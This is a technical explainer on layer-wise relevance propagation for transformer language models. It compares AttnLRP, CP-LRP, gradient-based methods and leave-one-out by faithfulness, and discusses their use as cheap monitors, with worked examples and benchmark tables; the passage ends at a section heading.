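# Relevance-based explanations of transformer predictions: how faithful they are and whether they can serve as cheap monitors

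## What an attribution is, and what it would take to be faithful

The transformer is the neural network design behind today's large language models. Given a text, it scores every word or word fragment that could come next. An attribution divides one of these scores among the parts of the input, or among the network's internal components, according to how much each contributed. A relevance-based explanation is an attribution computed by passing the score backward through the network, layer by layer, under fixed rules. The main family of such methods is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues published in 2015 for image classifiers and others later adapted to transformers.

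People want attributions to understand why a model gave a particular answer and to warn operators automatically when an answer relies on the wrong things. LRP is attractive for both purposes because it usually needs only one backward pass, the sweep from output to input that also computes gradients in training. Its value depends on whether its scores match what the network computed.

### From tokens to logits

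A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, its embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum at each token position to which every layer adds. A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: it computes a query, a key and a value vector at each position, compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, turns the comparisons into positive weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions. In the notation of You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*,

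A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d), O = AV

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax is the function that exponentiates a list of numbers and rescales them to sum to one. The other part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), is a small nonlinear network that works on each position separately. Normalization steps rescale the stream along the way and once more at the end. The model then multiplies the final vector at the last position by the unembedding matrix, which has one column per token in the vocabulary. Each product is a logit, the raw score of one candidate token, and a last softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

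Each attention and MLP block only adds to the residual stream, so the final vector is the sum of the last token's embedding and the outputs of all blocks at that position. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) starts from this sum. With the final normalization held fixed, a logit splits exactly into one term for each part of the sum. Splitting it by input token is much harder, because the output of a late block mixes information from many tokens.

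### Target, sign and conservation

The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines an attribution as a vector φ whose entry φᵢ is the signed contribution of feature i to a single number f(x). For a language model, the features are tokens. Each token enters the model as an embedding vector, so a method that scores every coordinate of the embedding has to sum those scores to get one score per token.

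The single number f(x) is the target, and someone has to choose it. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is" and removing the word "capital" would lower the logits of both "Paris" and "London" by 2 and leave every other logit alone. With the logit of "Paris" as target, "capital" contributed 2. With the difference of two logits as target, ℓ(Paris) − ℓ(London), it contributed nothing, because it does not favour one city over the other. A third choice is the log-probability,

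log p(y) = ℓ(y) − log Σᵥ exp ℓ(v)

where v runs over the whole vocabulary. Here the contribution lies between 0 and 2, depending on how much probability the other tokens hold. The log-probability has a further quirk. Its derivative with respect to the token's own logit is 1 − p(y), which is close to zero when the model is nearly certain, so scores that come from gradients shrink on confident predictions. Practice varies: Sarpong and Commey take the logit, while the token-removal recipe in Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes, takes the plain probability. Two attributions with different targets can disagree without either being wrong.

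A positive score means that the feature raised the target output, and a negative score means that the feature lowered it. Some methods take absolute values and lose this distinction. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) showed in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that losing it can matter. On a network that classified handwritten digits, blanking out the pixels with negative scores increased the target output. On a much larger image classifier, however, the gradient-based methods they tested predicted the sign poorly.

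Conservation is the requirement that the relevance entering a layer equals the relevance leaving it. If it holds at every layer, the input scores add up to the output:

Σᵢ Rᵢ = f(x)

A closely related property is completeness, Σᵢ φᵢ = f(x) − f(x′), where the baseline x′ is an input that represents the absence of every feature. The two properties agree when f(x′) is zero. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives the size and sign of a score their meaning, since a score of 3 then stands for 3 units of output. But a correct total is little evidence that the individual scores are right, because dividing the output equally among all tokens also conserves it without explaining anything about the prediction.

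Conservation also does not always hold in practice. *HiLRP* (2026), a study of transformers that classify images, measured how much relevance remained after the backward pass. AttnLRP, the variant that also sends relevance through the attention weights, kept 29% of it. CP-LRP, which holds those weights fixed, kept 82%.

### Three formulas on a linear model

Gradient × input multiplies each input by the output's derivative with respect to it:

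φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

An example from Ancona and colleagues shows why it matters to multiply each derivative by its input. A linear model predicts future capital as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The second investment has the larger derivative, so an investor should put the next unit of money there. But if the investments were 100,000 and 1,000, the first contributed 105,000 to the total and the second only 10,000. Explaining a given output usually calls for these contributions rather than the derivatives.

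Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, averages the derivative along a straight line from the baseline to the input:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The result satisfies completeness, at the price of 20 to 300 gradient computations instead of one. Leave-one-out (LOO) uses no derivatives at all. It removes one feature and records the change in the output:

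LOOᵢ = f(x) − f(x without i)

This takes one extra forward pass per feature, which You and colleagues consider prohibitive for modern models.

Take the linear model f(x) = 3x₁ − 4x₂ with inputs (2, 1). The output is 6 − 4 = 2. Gradient × input gives scores of 2 · 3 = +6 for x₁ and 1 · (−4) = −4 for x₂. LOO gives the same scores, because setting x₁ to zero lowers the output from 2 to −4, and setting x₂ to zero raises it from 2 to 6. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline also gives this pair, since the derivative is constant along the line. LRP does too, as You et al. note that relevance and LOO coincide in a purely linear network. In this model, the scores also sum to the effect of setting both inputs to zero, which lowers the output by 6 − 4 = 2.

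### Where the formulas part

Sundararajan and colleagues use a simple function to show how gradients can fail as attributions. Let f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU returns its argument if positive and 0 otherwise. The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the derivative is 0, so gradient × input gives a score of 0, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. LOO gives a score of 1. Integrated gradients also gives 1, because the derivative is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half, so its average is ½, which is multiplied by the input of 2.

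Products cause a different problem. For f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), an example from Sarpong and Commey, gradient × input and LOO still agree, but both give each input a score of 1, so the scores sum to 2 while the output is 1. Each input gets full credit because the output is 0 without it. Integrated gradients splits the credit evenly from a baseline of (0, 0), but gives all of it to x₂ from a baseline of (1, 0), because only x₂ changes along that path.

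LOO can fail too, as a two-input version of the flat function shows (last row of the table). Either input alone is enough for the full output, so removing just one changes nothing and LOO scores both at zero.

| Function | Inputs | Output | Gradient × input | LOO | Integrated gradients, zero baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x₁ − 4x₂ | (2, 1) | 2 | +6, −4 | +6, −4 | +6, −4 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
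| x₁x₂ | (1, 1) | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | ½, ½ |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) | (1, 1) | 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | ½, ½ |

A transformer contains all of these shapes. Attention multiplies weights by values, and both depend on the input. Softmax flattens out once one weight is near 1. A film review containing both "superb" and "excellent" may well behave like the last row.

A better formula of this kind will not remove the problem, because one number per feature cannot record how features interact. Ancona and colleagues proved that, for the methods in the table and the basic form of LRP, the scores of every subset of features add up to the effect of removing that subset if and only if the model behaves linearly.

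### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued against choosing between conflicting formulas by how sensible their heat-maps look. They separate plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the model's actual reasons. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

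An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking heat-maps, distrust the odd ones, and make better decisions, even though the highlighted tokens had nothing to do with the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg would also exclude human ratings from any test of faithfulness, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model.

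Jacovi and Goldberg found no consistent formal definition of faithfulness in the literature, only tests based on different assumptions. Some researchers require two models with identical predictions to receive identical explanations. Others require similar explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. Still others erase the highest-scoring words and expect the decision to change. These requirements can conflict. LOO uses only outputs, so it gives the same explanations for any two models with equal outputs. But it fails an erasure test on the last row of the table, where both inputs score zero even though erasing both changes the output from 1 to 0.

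Even within a single erasure test, which method looks more faithful can depend on how many inputs are deleted. Ancona and colleagues deleted pixels from a digit image one at a time, in the order of their scores. Following the leave-one-out (LOO) ranking changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, following the integrated gradients ranking changed it more.

We therefore have to name an intervention when we claim that an attribution is faithful. For the flat function at x = 2, gradient × input correctly predicts that a nudge to 1.9 will change nothing, but wrongly predicts the same for removal. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) include the intervention in their definition in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. An attribution is faithful with respect to a model, a family of interventions and a tolerance ξ if the change its scores predict differs from the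 observed change by at most ξ. They add that the model's training must have covered the altered inputs, since otherwise the observed change may only show how the model behaves on unfamiliar text.

The added condition suits its proposers, whose company, Guide Labs, trains its own model on masked text. Most next-token predictors have never seen a masked token. Still, the worry behind the condition is fair, and requiring a stated intervention and tolerance works for any model. LOO predicts the effects of single removals perfectly because it measures them directly, so a test against LOO is informative only for other methods that need less compute.

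Jacovi and Goldberg also thought it was a mistake to treat faithfulness as a yes-or-no question. An explanation is an approximation that loses information, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails. They proposed asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs.

### What a monitor needs

A monitor is a procedure that runs alongside a model and gives a score or an alarm about its behaviour. A human reader can skip a puzzling heat-map, but a monitor has to reduce the attribution for every input to a single number. Someone must therefore decide how to combine hundreds of token scores, for example by taking the share of relevance that falls on the user's question.

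A monitor also needs a threshold for raising an alarm and a known false-alarm rate at that threshold. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, of which 100 are bad, and a monitor catches 90 of them while raising a false alarm on 1% of the rest. It would raise 9,999 false alarms a day, and only about one alarm in 112 would be real. Researchers often report AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. AUROC is useful for comparing detectors, but it averages over all thresholds and does not give the false-alarm rate at the threshold an operator would use.

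Attribution methods also differ in how much compute they need. On a prompt of 1,000 tokens, LOO needs 1,000 extra forward passes for a single target. Gradient × input and LRP need one backward pass, but an answer of 500 tokens has 500 possible targets, so the operator must pick one, add several together or run a separate backward pass for each. Among the alternative monitoring signals, the model's output probabilities require no extra compute, and an activation probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input, requires very little.

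An attribution's faithfulness does not determine whether it can help detect errors. A program that counted punctuation marks in Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary heat-maps would catch every error, even though the heat-maps are unfaithful by design. A perfectly faithful attribution would not help detect errors if the model relied on the same tokens to the same degree for right and wrong answers.

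## How relevance is passed back through a transformer

LRP starts by setting the chosen logit's relevance to its own value and every other logit's relevance to zero. It then works back to the tokens, using a rule at each step to divide the relevance of the outputs among the inputs. Transformers need rules for linear layers, activation functions, normalization, products of two computed quantities, and the softmax inside attention.

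Attention is the hardest part of a transformer to pass relevance back through. A token can affect the output through the information in its value vector, and also by drawing attention towards itself and away from other tokens. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) proposed CP-LRP, which assigns relevance only for the information in the value vector. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method of the same name that assigns relevance for both effects.

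### Linear layers

A linear layer computes zⱼ = Σᵢ Wⱼᵢxᵢ + bⱼ, where W holds the weights and b the biases. The epsilon rule gives each input the same share of the relevance as it contributed to the output:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ Wⱼᵢxᵢ · Rⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ))

In the earlier example, 3x₁ − 4x₂ at (2, 1), if the full output of 2 arrives as relevance, the inputs receive +6 and −4. If only 1 arrives, they receive +3 and −2. The rule also applies to the unembedding matrix, the projections that produce queries, keys and values, and the additions in the residual stream.

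The small number ε is included because zⱼ can come close to zero, as *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) explains in its account of the AttnLRP rules. Suppose contributions of +5 and −4.99 give an output of 0.01, and the output's relevance is 1. Without ε, the contributions receive scores of 500 and −499. With ε = 0.01, the scores are 250 and −249.5, which add up to only 0.5, so ε has absorbed half of the relevance. In practice ε can be much smaller, because a neuron with a tiny output normally receives a tiny relevance. If a rule higher up in the network breaks this pattern, the scores can still become very large.

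The bias bⱼ also absorbs relevance. Bach and colleagues treated it as an extra input neuron, so total relevance is formally conserved, but the bias's share never reaches a token. Ali and colleagues found small gaps between the output and the sum of the scores, and thought biases were the likely cause.

Large contributions of opposite sign also make attributions noisy in deep networks. The gamma rule dampens this noise by giving extra weight to contributions that have the same sign as the output. With zᵢⱼ = Wⱼᵢxᵢ, and a superscript + for keeping only positive values, the rule for a positive output is

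Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ + γzᵢⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ / (zⱼ + γ Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺)

For a negative output, the rule boosts the negative contributions instead. With γ = 1, the scores of +6 and −4 shrink to +3 and −1. As γ grows without limit, they approach +2 and 0, and the rule keeps only the positive contributions. Achtibat and colleagues used the gamma rule only in vision transformers, because they saw no such noise in language models. They had to tune γ to the model and the dataset.

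For nonlinear steps, Achtibat and colleagues use a general recipe, Deep Taylor Decomposition. It replaces each function with a linear approximation:

fⱼ(x) = Σᵢ Jⱼᵢxᵢ + b̃ⱼ

Here Jⱼᵢ is the derivative of output j with respect to input i at some reference point, and b̃ⱼ is the remainder after the linear terms. Input i receives the share Jⱼᵢxᵢ / fⱼ of output j's relevance. This rule doesn't specify where to take the derivatives or what to do with the remainder b̃ⱼ. LRP variants differ mostly in how they handle the remainder.

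### Activation functions

An activation function such as ReLU turns one number into one other number, so there is nothing to divide. The identity rule passes all the relevance on:

R(z) = R(σ(z))

Gradient × input would multiply the relevance by z · σ′(z)/σ(z) at this point. For ReLU with a positive input, this factor is 1 and the two methods agree. Many transformers use the smoother GELU, which multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Its factor is about 1.29 at z = 1 and about −0.53 at z = −1, so without the identity rule, relevance would grow by about 29% in the first case and change sign in the second, even though the neuron has no second input to account for the difference.

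According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions of CP-LRP used LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and had no special rule for MLP activations. Studies that report results for "CP-LRP" may therefore have used different procedures.

### Normalization and the frozen denominator

LayerNorm, the usual normalization step in older transformers, subtracts the mean of a vector and divides by its standard deviation:

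yᵢ = (xᵢ − mean(x)) / √(Var(x) + δ)

where δ is a small constant. Learned weights and biases follow, and the epsilon rule can handle those. The division causes the difficulty. Ali and colleagues proved that under gradient × input, the relevance below this step adds up to only δ/(Var(x) + δ) of the relevance above it. With a variance of 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, about one millionth is left. The reason is that doubling every input also doubles the standard deviation, so the output barely changes.

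The problem is most extreme for a vector of two numbers. For x = (3, 1), the mean is 2, the variance is 1 and, ignoring δ, the output is (1, −1). Any pair with x₁ > x₂ gives the same output, so all derivatives are zero and gradient × input scores both inputs 0. Ali and colleagues instead treat the denominator as a constant. The first output is then ½x₁ − ½x₂, and the inputs receive +1.5 and −0.5, which add up to the output of 1.

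AttnLRP treats the division in the same way, though Achtibat and colleagues derive the rule from a Taylor expansion around zero. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean, so relevance passes through each coordinate unchanged. With either kind of normalization, freezing the denominator means no component gets credit or blame for changing the scale of the whole vector.

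### Products and the half rule

As the example x₁x₂ showed, crediting each factor with the whole product counts the output twice. AttnLRP uses the half rule. For a product c = ab,

R(a) = R(b) = ½R(c)

The Taylor recipe gives the same split. Each linear term equals ab, so they sum to 2ab and the remainder is −ab. Dividing the remainder equally leaves ½ab for each factor. The half rule also matches the Shapley value from game theory, which averages a factor's effect over every order in which the factors could be added. If both factors start at zero, adding the first leaves the product at zero and adding the second changes it to ab. Each factor comes second in half of the orders, so its average effect is ½ab.

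For attention, let Aⱼᵢ be the weight that position j gives to position i, Vᵢₚ coordinate p of the value at position i, and Oⱼₚ the resulting output. Combining the epsilon rule for the sum with the half rule for each product gives

R(Aⱼᵢ) = Σₚ AⱼᵢVᵢₚ · R(Oⱼₚ) / (2Oⱼₚ + ε)

R(Vᵢₚ) = Σⱼ AⱼᵢVᵢₚ · R(Oⱼₚ) / (2Oⱼₚ + ε)

AttnLRP applies the same rule to the product of queries and keys. Many recent models also multiply two branches inside the MLP, and *RelP* (2025) recommends the half rule for these gates.

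CP-LRP does not need to split the product. It treats the attention weights as constants, which makes the step linear in the values, and then applies the epsilon rule with ε set to zero:

R(Vᵢₚ) = Σⱼ AⱼᵢVᵢₚ · R(Oⱼₚ) / Oⱼₚ

The weights receive nothing, and neither do the queries and keys that produced them.

### One attention step by hand

Suppose one position attends to two tokens with weights 0.75 and 0.25, and the tokens' values are single numbers, 4 and −2. The output is 0.75 · 4 + 0.25 · (−2) = 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. We set the relevance passed back to this output to 2.5 as well.

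CP-LRP gives the two values 3 and −0.5. AttnLRP gives them half as much, 1.5 and −0.25, and gives the same amounts to the two attention weights. Both methods conserve relevance at this point, but AttnLRP still has to carry the weights' share of 1.25 back through the softmax to the attention logits, the scaled query–key comparisons that produced the weights. For a softmax with inputs xᵢ and outputs sᵢ, the AttnLRP rule is

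R(xᵢ) = xᵢ · (R(sᵢ) − sᵢ Σⱼ R(sⱼ))

The subtracted term accounts for the attention that raising one logit takes away from the other tokens. Attention logits of ln 3 and 0 produce the weights in the example, because e^(ln 3) = 3 and e⁰ = 1. The first logit receives ln 3 · (1.5 − 0.75 · 1.25) ≈ 0.62. The second receives 0 because the rule multiplies by the logit, which is 0.

| Relevance of | First token | Second token | Sum |
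|---|---|---|---|
| Values, CP-LRP | 3 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| Values, AttnLRP | 1.5 | −0.25 | 1.25 |
| Attention weights, AttnLRP | 1.5 | −0.25 | 1.25 |
| Attention logits, AttnLRP | 0.62 | 0 | 0.62 |

About half of the weights' share, 0.63 out of 1.25, does not reach the logits. Achtibat and colleagues assign it to the remainder of the Taylor expansion, which they describe as a hidden bias term that absorbs part of the relevance. They regard this relevance as preserved, following the convention for ordinary biases, but no token receives it. In this step, 1.87 of the original 2.5 continues towards the input. Similar losses over many layers may be one reason why AttnLRP lost so much relevance in the *HiLRP* measurements.

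Ali and colleagues favour strict conservation, which leaves no relevance unassigned. Achtibat and colleagues reply that the softmax is a special case. A product is zero when its inputs are zero, but a softmax over N inputs still gives 1/N when every logit is zero, so part of its output cannot come from the logits. This is a good reason to leave some relevance unassigned, but it does not show that 0.63 is the right amount. In the example, setting both logits to zero would make the weights equal and lower the output from 2.5 to 1. The logits therefore made a difference of 1.5, but AttnLRP assigns them 0.62 and CP-LRP assigns them nothing. However, if we hold the weights fixed and set one value to zero at a time, the output changes by exactly that value's CP-LRP score.

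### Why the softmax needs its own rule

Before AttnLRP, some researchers tried to conserve all the relevance that arrives at the softmax, either by applying the identity rule or by dividing the remainder equally among the logits. This can fail, as in the worked example, where the second attention weight has a relevance of −0.25 and the identity rule would pass this on to a logit whose value is exactly 0. At the next step down, the epsilon rule would divide −0.25 by ε alone. With ε = 10⁻⁶, every contribution to that logit would be magnified 250,000 times. Leaving out the remainder avoids this division, but Achtibat and colleagues show that it can flip the sign of the scores.

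The developers of AttnLRP compared the options on a question about how high climbers got on Mount Everest in 1922. With AttnLRP and CP-LRP, all scores lay between −4 and 4. With the identity rule or an equal division of the remainder, they ranged from −10¹⁵ to 10¹⁵, and the heat-maps looked like random noise. AttnLRP gave its highest score to the correct token in the text. CP-LRP put a lot of relevance on the marker that opens the sequence and highlighted several unrelated words. This is a single example chosen by the developers, but the extremely large scores follow from the arithmetic.

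As You and colleagues point out, CP-LRP does not use the softmax rule, because it passes no relevance to the attention weights. This makes CP-LRP simpler and numerically safer, but its explanations leave out how the model computed those weights.

### Running LRP as gradient × input

These rules look as if they require a custom backward pass, but ordinary gradient software can do most of the work. Write the relevance of each quantity as its value times a modified gradient, Rⱼ = zⱼgⱼ. With ε set to zero, the epsilon rule becomes

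Rᵢ = Σⱼ Wⱼᵢxᵢ · zⱼgⱼ / zⱼ = xᵢ · Σⱼ Wⱼᵢgⱼ

The division cancels, and the sum on the right is what a normal backward pass computes for a linear layer. For the other steps, a programmer can rewrite the forward pass so that its output stays the same but its gradient changes. The main tool is the detach operation, which makes the software treat a computed quantity as a constant. In the table, const(·) marks a detached quantity.

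| Step | Rewritten forward pass | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer or residual addition | no change | both |
| LayerNorm | (x − mean(x)) / const(√(Var(x) + δ)) | both |
| Activation function | z · const(σ(z)/z) | AttnLRP, later versions of CP-LRP |
| Weights times values | const(A) · V | CP-LRP |
| Weights times values | ½AV + ½const(AV) | AttnLRP |
| Queries times keys | ½QKᵀ + ½const(QKᵀ) | AttnLRP |
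| Softmax in attention | no change | AttnLRP |

The softmax keeps its normal derivative because the AttnLRP rule for softmax is already gradient × input. In the worked example, the halved gradients for the two attention weights are 2 and −1. The softmax derivative turns these into a gradient of 0.75 · (2 − 1.25) = 0.5625 for the first logit, and multiplying by that logit's value, ln 3, gives 0.62 again. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), which applies LRP to forecasting models, also multiplies the input by a gradient with modified local derivatives, computed in one backward pass.

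Without the changes, the relevance scores for the same attention step add up to about twice the output. Plain gradient × input assigns 3 and −0.5 to the values, which already add up to the output of 2.5. It also assigns about 1.24 each to the queries and keys, for a total of 4.97. Ali and colleagues derived a general formula for this excess, assuming for simplicity that the inputs have a mean of zero. The excess equals twice the covariance between attention logits and values, weighted by how much the covariance matters for the output. They also compared score totals with outputs in whole networks. In a transformer that classified handwritten digits, the gradient × input totals were almost anticorrelated with the model's output, while the CP-LRP totals followed it closely.

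Ali and colleagues then tested which changes matter most. They started with a text of placeholder tokens, restored the original tokens from most to least relevant, and measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability, where higher is better. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, random ordering scored 0.664 and plain gradient × input scored 0.847. Detaching only the attention weights raised the score to 0.855, detaching only the LayerNorm denominator raised it to 0.907, and detaching both raised it to 0.908. On IMDB, another set of film reviews, detaching only the attention weights lowered the score from 0.920 to 0.911.

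The attention rule contributed more in a second test, which removed the least relevant tokens first and measured the error in the logits. On SST-2, the error fell from 2.10 to 1.78 with the LayerNorm change alone and to 1.56 with both changes. The full method had the best score on all nine datasets in both tests. Still, normalization seems to have been the bigger problem for gradient × input, although later debate has mostly been about attention.

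### The 2024 comparison of AttnLRP with CP-LRP

Achtibat and colleagues compared AttnLRP with earlier methods on an image classifier and three language models. For the classifier and LLaMa 2-7b, they replaced inputs with a neutral baseline, once from most to least relevant and once in the opposite order. The score is the area between the two curves of the model's output, and a larger area indicates a better ranking. For the other two models, they used SQuAD v2, a set of questions about short texts with annotated answers, and recorded how often the highest-scoring token lay in the annotated answer. The table also shows, in brackets, how well all the positive scores overlapped with that answer.

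| Method | ViT-B-16, ImageNet | LLaMa 2-7b, IMDB | LLaMa 2-7b, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7b, SQuAD v2 | Flan-T5-XL, SQuAD v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 (0.09) | 0.03 (0.08) |
| Gradient × input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 (0.35) | 0.60 (0.39) |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 (0.44) | 0.10 (0.16) |
| Gradient-weighted attention rollout | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 (0.40) | 0.94 (0.53) |
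| AtMan | 0.70 | −0.20 | 3.31 | 0.86 (0.83) | 0.88 (0.80) |
| CP-LRP, epsilon rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 (0.40) | 0.91 (0.83) |
| CP-LRP, gamma rule | 6.06 | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 (0.72) | 0.94 (0.84) |

Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all layers, and the version in the table also weights them by their gradients. AtMan suppresses the attention to one token at a time and measures the effect.

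AttnLRP had the best score in all three replacement tests, but the reasons differ between models. On the image classifier, nearly all of the gain over CP-LRP came from the gamma rule. Adding this rule to CP-LRP raised the score from 2.53 to 6.06, and AttnLRP scored only 0.13 higher than that. On LLaMa 2, AttnLRP scored 45% higher than CP-LRP on film reviews and 39% higher on Wikipedia text. Some of this gain may come from the MLPs rather than attention, because LLaMa 2 also multiplies two branches inside its MLPs.

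The same caution applies to Mixtral, where the gap was largest, at 96% against 50%. Mixtral sends each token to a few specialized sub-networks and uses a further softmax to weight each one. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the gap to these extra nonlinear parts. The difference was only 3 percentage points on Flan-T5-XL, which has standard attention and no such sub-networks.

The SQuAD columns also measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, as Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge, since a model may rely on words outside the annotated answer. On SQuAD, AtMan's scores overlapped better with the answers than AttnLRP's did for Mixtral, and gradient-weighted rollout matched AttnLRP's accuracy for Flan-T5-XL.

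Researchers continued to use frozen attention weights after the comparison. *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes DAVE, another 2026 method that, like CP-LRP, holds the attention weights and LayerNorm statistics fixed and passes relevance only through the values.

### Rules for operations instead of layers

Most LRP software attaches its rules to whole modules, such as an attention block or a normalization layer, so every new architecture needs new code. The library that accompanies AttnLRP, for example, keeps a modified copy of each model family it supports. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, proposed DynamicLRP to avoid this work. It defines rules for 47 basic tensor operations, such as addition, matrix multiplication and reshaping, and applies them to the computation graph that gradient software already builds. Each node in this graph is one operation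 call. A new architecture needs no new rules if it uses only those 47 operations.

The main difficulty is that the graph stores only the values needed to compute gradients. For c = a + b, both derivatives are 1, so the software does not keep a and b. LRP needs both values to divide the relevance of c between them. DynamicLRP therefore creates a placeholder, which Lee and Millan Arias call a promise, and continues down the graph until it finds a node with enough stored information to recompute the missing values. It then applies the postponed rules along the path it has covered.

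Residual connections can cause a deadlock when one branch needs a value from beyond a node that is itself waiting for that branch. DynamicLRP resolves this by letting placeholders, called promises, move ahead of the normal order. RoBERTa-large, a 24-layer language model, needed 243 promises in a graph of 1,465 nodes.

Lee and Millan Arias report that their rules covered 31,440 of 31,465 nodes, or 99.92%, across 15 models for text, images, audio and combinations of these. The models included Llama 3.2, the speech recognizer Whisper, and Mamba, a language model without attention. Of the 25 uncovered nodes, 24 were a variant of the split operation in Mamba, and one was a weight-normalization step in a speech model.

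Coverage is not faithfulness. It only means that a rule exists for an operation, and a rule that divided relevance equally among all inputs would achieve the same coverage. DynamicLRP's own rule for addition shows how much the choice can matter. It divides relevance in proportion to absolute values:

R(a) = R(c) · |a| / (|a| + |b|)

If a = 6 and b = −4 are added and their sum receives a relevance of 2, the epsilon rule assigns +6 to a and −4 to b, while the DynamicLRP rule assigns 1.2 and 0.8. Both pairs add up to 2. The DynamicLRP rule uses absolute values, which keeps the scores from exploding when the two terms nearly cancel, but b gets a positive score even though it lowered the sum. Every residual connection in a transformer is an addition, so this can happen at each attention and MLP block.

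Lee and Millan Arias tested the quality of the explanations on four of the 15 models. For the test on the image classifier ViT-B-16, they set up DynamicLRP to imitate AttnLRP and to skip the softmax. Both methods scored 1.46 in a replacement test similar to the one from 2024, which mainly confirms that the new software can reproduce an existing method. On VGG16, an older image network without attention, DynamicLRP scored 1.77 and a standard LRP library 1.69.

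On SQuAD v2, the top-scoring token was in the annotated answer for 93.7% of the questions with RoBERTa-large and 95.1% with Flan-T5-large. It was in the model's own predicted answer for 97.5% and 98.6%, respectively. The second comparison is closer to a test of faithfulness because it uses the model's prediction rather than the annotated answer. Lee and Millan Arias report only coverage for the other 11 models, which include Llama 3.2, Whisper and Mamba.

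## Where relevance departs from what the model computes

Conservation fixes only the sum of the scores. The rules determine how that sum is divided among the inputs, and each rule uses only the quantities at its own step. Two networks with identical outputs can therefore get different explanations if they reach those outputs by different steps.

### The order of multiplication

You et al. demonstrate this with the product x₁x₂x₃ at inputs 2, 3 and 4, where the output is 24. A network can compute it as (x₁x₂)x₃ or as x₁(x₂x₃). In the first case, AttnLRP's half rule gives 12 to x₃ and 12 to the product x₁x₂, which is then split into 6 each for x₁ and x₂. In the second case, x₁ gets 12, and x₂ and x₃ get 6 each.

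| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half rule, (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Half rule, x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| LOO | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

Both half-rule results conserve relevance exactly, so checking the total would not reveal a problem. Yet nothing about the function justifies giving one input twice as much relevance as another, since setting any of the three to zero lowers the output by 24. The half rule matches the Shapley values for two factors, but applying it twice to three factors does not give their Shapley values, which are 8 each.

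Implementation invariance requires that two networks computing the same function get the same explanation. LOO and integrated gradients satisfy it because they depend only on the function. Sundararajan and colleagues showed in 2017 that LRP can violate it when someone rearranges a network's ReLU units, and the example above shows the same problem with products.

Ordinary attention has a softmax between its two matrix products, so they cannot be regrouped. Linear attention omits the softmax, so (QKᵀ)V and Q(KᵀV) give the same output. You et al. trained a small linear-attention network on MNIST handwritten digits and ran it in both orders with the same weights. The AttnLRP scores from the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79. Their correlations with LOO, which here meant setting one pixel at a time to zero, were 0.07 and −0.07. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both versions,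 but their correlation with LOO was −0.37, so implementation invariance does not guarantee agreement with LOO.

These correlations call for some caution because the network classified only 85% of the digits correctly and You et al. rescaled each set of scores to sum to one. This rescaling reverses every sign when the original total is negative, which could have distorted the averages.

As a possible remedy, You and colleagues suggest propagating relevance through a whole attention block in one step, so that the order of operations inside it no longer matters. They did not test this.

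### A shift that leaves the softmax unchanged

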